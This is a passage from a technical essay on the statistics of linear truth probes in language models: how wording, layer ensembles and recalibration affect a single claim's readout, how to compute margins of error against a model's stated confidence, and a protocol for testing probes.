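Averaging probes from several layers may also reduce the error in a single readout by less than the number of probes suggests. It reduces errors specific to one layer, but every layer processes the same words, so layers can share errors caused by wording. Suppose an ensemble covers six layers, and changes in wording move one claim's logit with a variance of 1 at each layer. If half of that variance is common to all six layers and the rest is independent, the average has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/6 = 0.58, compared with 0.17 for an average over six independent wordings. Cho and colleagues found groups of neighbouring layers whose probe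 directions had an average similarity of 0.81, so probes within a group probably make many of the same errors.

Ensembles can also include bad layers. At around layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain city facts still score false negated statements about cities above true ones. If a six-layer ensemble trained on such data had its shallowest probe there, that probe would pull the average the wrong way on negations. Choosing training data for an ensemble therefore takes as much care as choosing it for a single probe.

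### The parts of one claim's logit

To work out how much variation remains after these choices, it helps to divide the logit for claim i under wording w into five parts:

z_iw = μ + c_i + s_w + d_iw + e_iw

- μ is the overall level of the probe's logits.
- c_i is the claim's own value, which stays the same under every wording.
- s_w is the shift that wording w causes in all claims.
- d_iw is the interaction, the further change that wording w causes in claim i alone.
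- e_iw is residual noise.

Here is an example with invented logits for three claims, with the readouts in brackets:

| Claim | Wording A | Wording B | B after correction | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 (0.88) | 0.5 (0.62) | 1.5 (0.82) | −0.5 |
| Q | 1.0 (0.73) | 1.0 (0.73) | 2.0 (0.88) | +1.0 |
| R | −1.0 (0.27) | −2.5 (0.08) | −1.5 (0.18) | −0.5 |

Wording B lowers the logits by 1 on average. Recalibration removes this common shift by adding 1 to every claim's logit, but the interaction between wording and claim remains. Claim Q changed the most relative to the other claims, although it seemed stable before recalibration.

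Recalibration can remove the common shift only for wordings on which the developer has calibrated the probe. If a user introduces a new wording, its unknown shift adds to the uncertainty. Platt scaling may also multiply every logit by a number below 1. This shrinks the interaction and the differences between claims by the same factor, so the probe is no better at telling claims apart.

Some evidence suggests that the shifts shared across questions can be large. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that the prompt template explained more of the variance in next-token logits than the question did in every model tested except two small GPT-2 models. The study's comparison did not cover probes, and it left out the interaction between template and question.

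Averaging a claim's logits over k independent wordings divides the interaction variance σ²_d by k, just as it does when researchers compare models. The residual variance is also divided by k if the noise is independent across wordings.

A frozen probe gives identical scores for identical text, so residual noise appears only when something else varies, such as the random seed used in training or a newly sampled answer. Experimenters need repeated measurements to separate this noise from the interaction. Hung took five for each combination in the study of AI preferences. Variation between the repeats made up 31.1% of the total, and would have looked like an interaction if each combination had been measured only once.

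Recalibration and averaging don't remove an error that all wordings of a claim share, such as a low score for a whole topic like court dates, because that error is part of c_i. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes a similar effect in components of the feed-forward networks. Their activations fall in a different range for each question, and true answers differ consistently from false ones only within that range. If a probe's readout had a similar offset for each question, rewording the question might not remove it, but comparing the readouts of two answers to the same question would cancel it.

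### Published estimates of the interaction

A control experiment by Cho and colleagues comes close to measuring the interaction for a truth probe. They gave Qwen2-7B a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 817 TruthfulQA questions. Each answer appeared in five versions, once on its own and once after each of the prefixes "The answer is:", "To be precise," "In other words," and "Simply put,". They projected the 8,170 activations from layer 20 onto a few dimensions that vary strongly with correctness. The variance was 242.80 between versions of the same answer and 4,223.64 between answers. Cho and colleagues conclude that wording contributes only 5.4% of the variance.

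Wording may account for a larger share of the variance in a single readout. The paper calls the ratio of the two figures an F-ratio. In a standard F-ratio with five versions per answer, the larger figure estimates five times the variance between answers plus the variance between versions. If the paper uses this definition, the variance between answers is (4,223.64 − 242.80)/5 = 796, and wording accounts for 243/(796 + 243), or 23%.

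This figure includes any shift that a prefix causes in all answers, so the interaction alone would be smaller. But natural paraphrases might produce a larger interaction, because the prefixes leave the answer and its last token unchanged. The figures also describe positions in a small subspace, not logits, so a developer can't use them to calculate a margin of error for a readout.

A frozen probe trained on the plain answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on the reworded answers to new questions, compared with 0.998 on its training data. Most of this drop is probably due to overfitting, since probes for the same model scored 0.94 on new questions in the original wording. The prefixes therefore seem to have lowered the AUROC only slightly.

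The readout for a single claim can change greatly with wording even when the AUROC is high. Suppose every true claim has an average logit of 1, every false claim has an average of −1, and the interaction has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a true and a false claim then averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2, so the true claim scores higher 92% of the time. Yet a single true claim's readout could easily range from 0.28 to 0.95, depending on the wording.

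### A margin of error for one claim

The same arithmetic shows when a gap between the readout and stated confidence is too large for wording to explain. Take a claim with a mean readout of 0.70, which corresponds to a logit of 0.85, and again assume an interaction with a standard deviation of 1 logit. Both values are invented. If recalibration has removed the common shift and the interactions are independent and normally distributed, the 95% band is

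0.85 ± 1.96/√k

| Wordings averaged | Band in logits | Band in readouts | Stated 0.75 | Stated 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.11 to 2.81 | 0.25 to 0.94 | Inside | Just outside |
| 9 | 0.19 to 1.50 | 0.55 to 0.82 | Inside | Far outside |

With one wording, the probe reading provides little evidence against the model's stated confidence. A stated confidence of 0.75 is well inside the band. A confidence of 0.95 is just outside, but it would be inside if the standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1. With nine wordings, 0.75 is still compatible with the probe reading, but 0.95 is more than six standard errors away. Differences in wording are then very unlikely to explain the gap, although the probe may still be wrong for another reason.

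The developer should average the logits, then convert the average to a readout. Averaging the readouts would pull the score towards 0.5, giving about 0.67 in this example.

The nine wordings also have to be independent. If they share a style, so that their interactions have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.3) = 2.6 independent wordings, and the band widens to between 0.41 and 0.89. Adding more wordings also can't remove an error shared by all possible wordings. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the band would still run from 0.47 to 0.86 however many wordings were used.

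### Checking many claims at once

A probe that is too unstable to check one claim can still be useful for a large set. Suppose the model's stated probability is 0.95 for each of 400 answers, and each answer has the same mean logit and interaction as in the example. With one wording per answer, the readouts have a standard deviation of about 0.19. The standard deviation of their average is only 0.19/√400, or about 0.01, because high and low readouts partly cancel. An average readout of 0.67 is good evidence that the probe's readouts differ from the model's stated probabilities across the set as a whole, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

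Averaging reduces only errors that differ from claim to claim. If all 400 answers use the same template and the template lowers every logit by 1, the average will be too low however many answers the developer adds. Recalibrating on labelled claims from the same source and in the same template corrects the average. The developer could also use those labels to measure the model's overconfidence directly, so the probe is mainly useful for later answers without labels.

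Checking answers one by one also produces more false alarms as the set grows. If a developer flags every answer whose stated confidence is outside its 95% band, wording alone will trigger about 50 flags per 1,000 answers, even if the probe and the model agree on all of them.

### A protocol for testing a probe

The following steps would measure the variation that remains in one probe:

1. Divide the labelled claims into separate sets for training, choosing the layer and token, recalibration, and final testing. Keep all wordings of a claim in the same set. The smaller training set need not cost much: a classifier based on class averages reached an AUROC of 0.869 with 100 labels and 0.907 with 400 in the Qwen2-7B experiments of Cho and colleagues.
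2. Reproduce a published result to check the code. Casademunt and colleagues did this with an existing deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B before training probes for their Chinese models.
3. Choose the layer and the token rule on the second set, which should include negations and the kinds of template and context expected in use. Then freeze both, along with the probe's weights.
4. Write several wordings, check that they keep the meaning, and score every claim under every wording. If the claims are a model's own answers, score the original text as well, because the model only reads the reworded versions.
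5. Recalibrate on the third set. If users will supply their own wordings, fit one correction to all wordings together and test it on wordings left out of the fit.
6. Estimate the interaction on the final test claims. For each logit, subtract the claim's average and the wording's average, then add the overall average. With n claims and k wordings, the sum of the squared results divided by (n − 1)(k − 1) estimates the interaction variance, including any residual noise.
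7. Report AUROC, calibration and the common shift for every wording, not just the average or the best. Give the frozen probe's scores beside those of refitted probes, as Jayabahu recommends, with the uncertainty of each.
8. Train a classifier on the text alone and report its AUROC on the same claims.

Three wordings are too few for the fourth step if the developer wants to estimate the typical size of the common shifts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulated 200 studies in which a judge scored 210 responses under three phrasings. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimated reliability were 0.667 and 0.988, so phrasing could appear to matter a lot in one study and hardly at all in another. If the shifts are normally distributed, an estimate of their variance from three wordings will usually fall between 0.05 and 3 times the true value. With nine wordings,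 the range is 0.34 to 1.9 times.

The interaction is easier to estimate because every claim contributes to it. With 200 claims and three wordings, the divisor in the sixth step is 398. But the result is an average over the claims and wordings tested. A claim with an unusual technical term may vary more than average, and so may any claim in a style the developer did not include.

The text-only classifier should use words as well as length. Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595 on the prompts that Noël could separate almost perfectly by their words. Cho and colleagues report 0.54 for a length-only probe on TruthfulQA. This rules out length as the explanation for their results, but vocabulary could still explain them.
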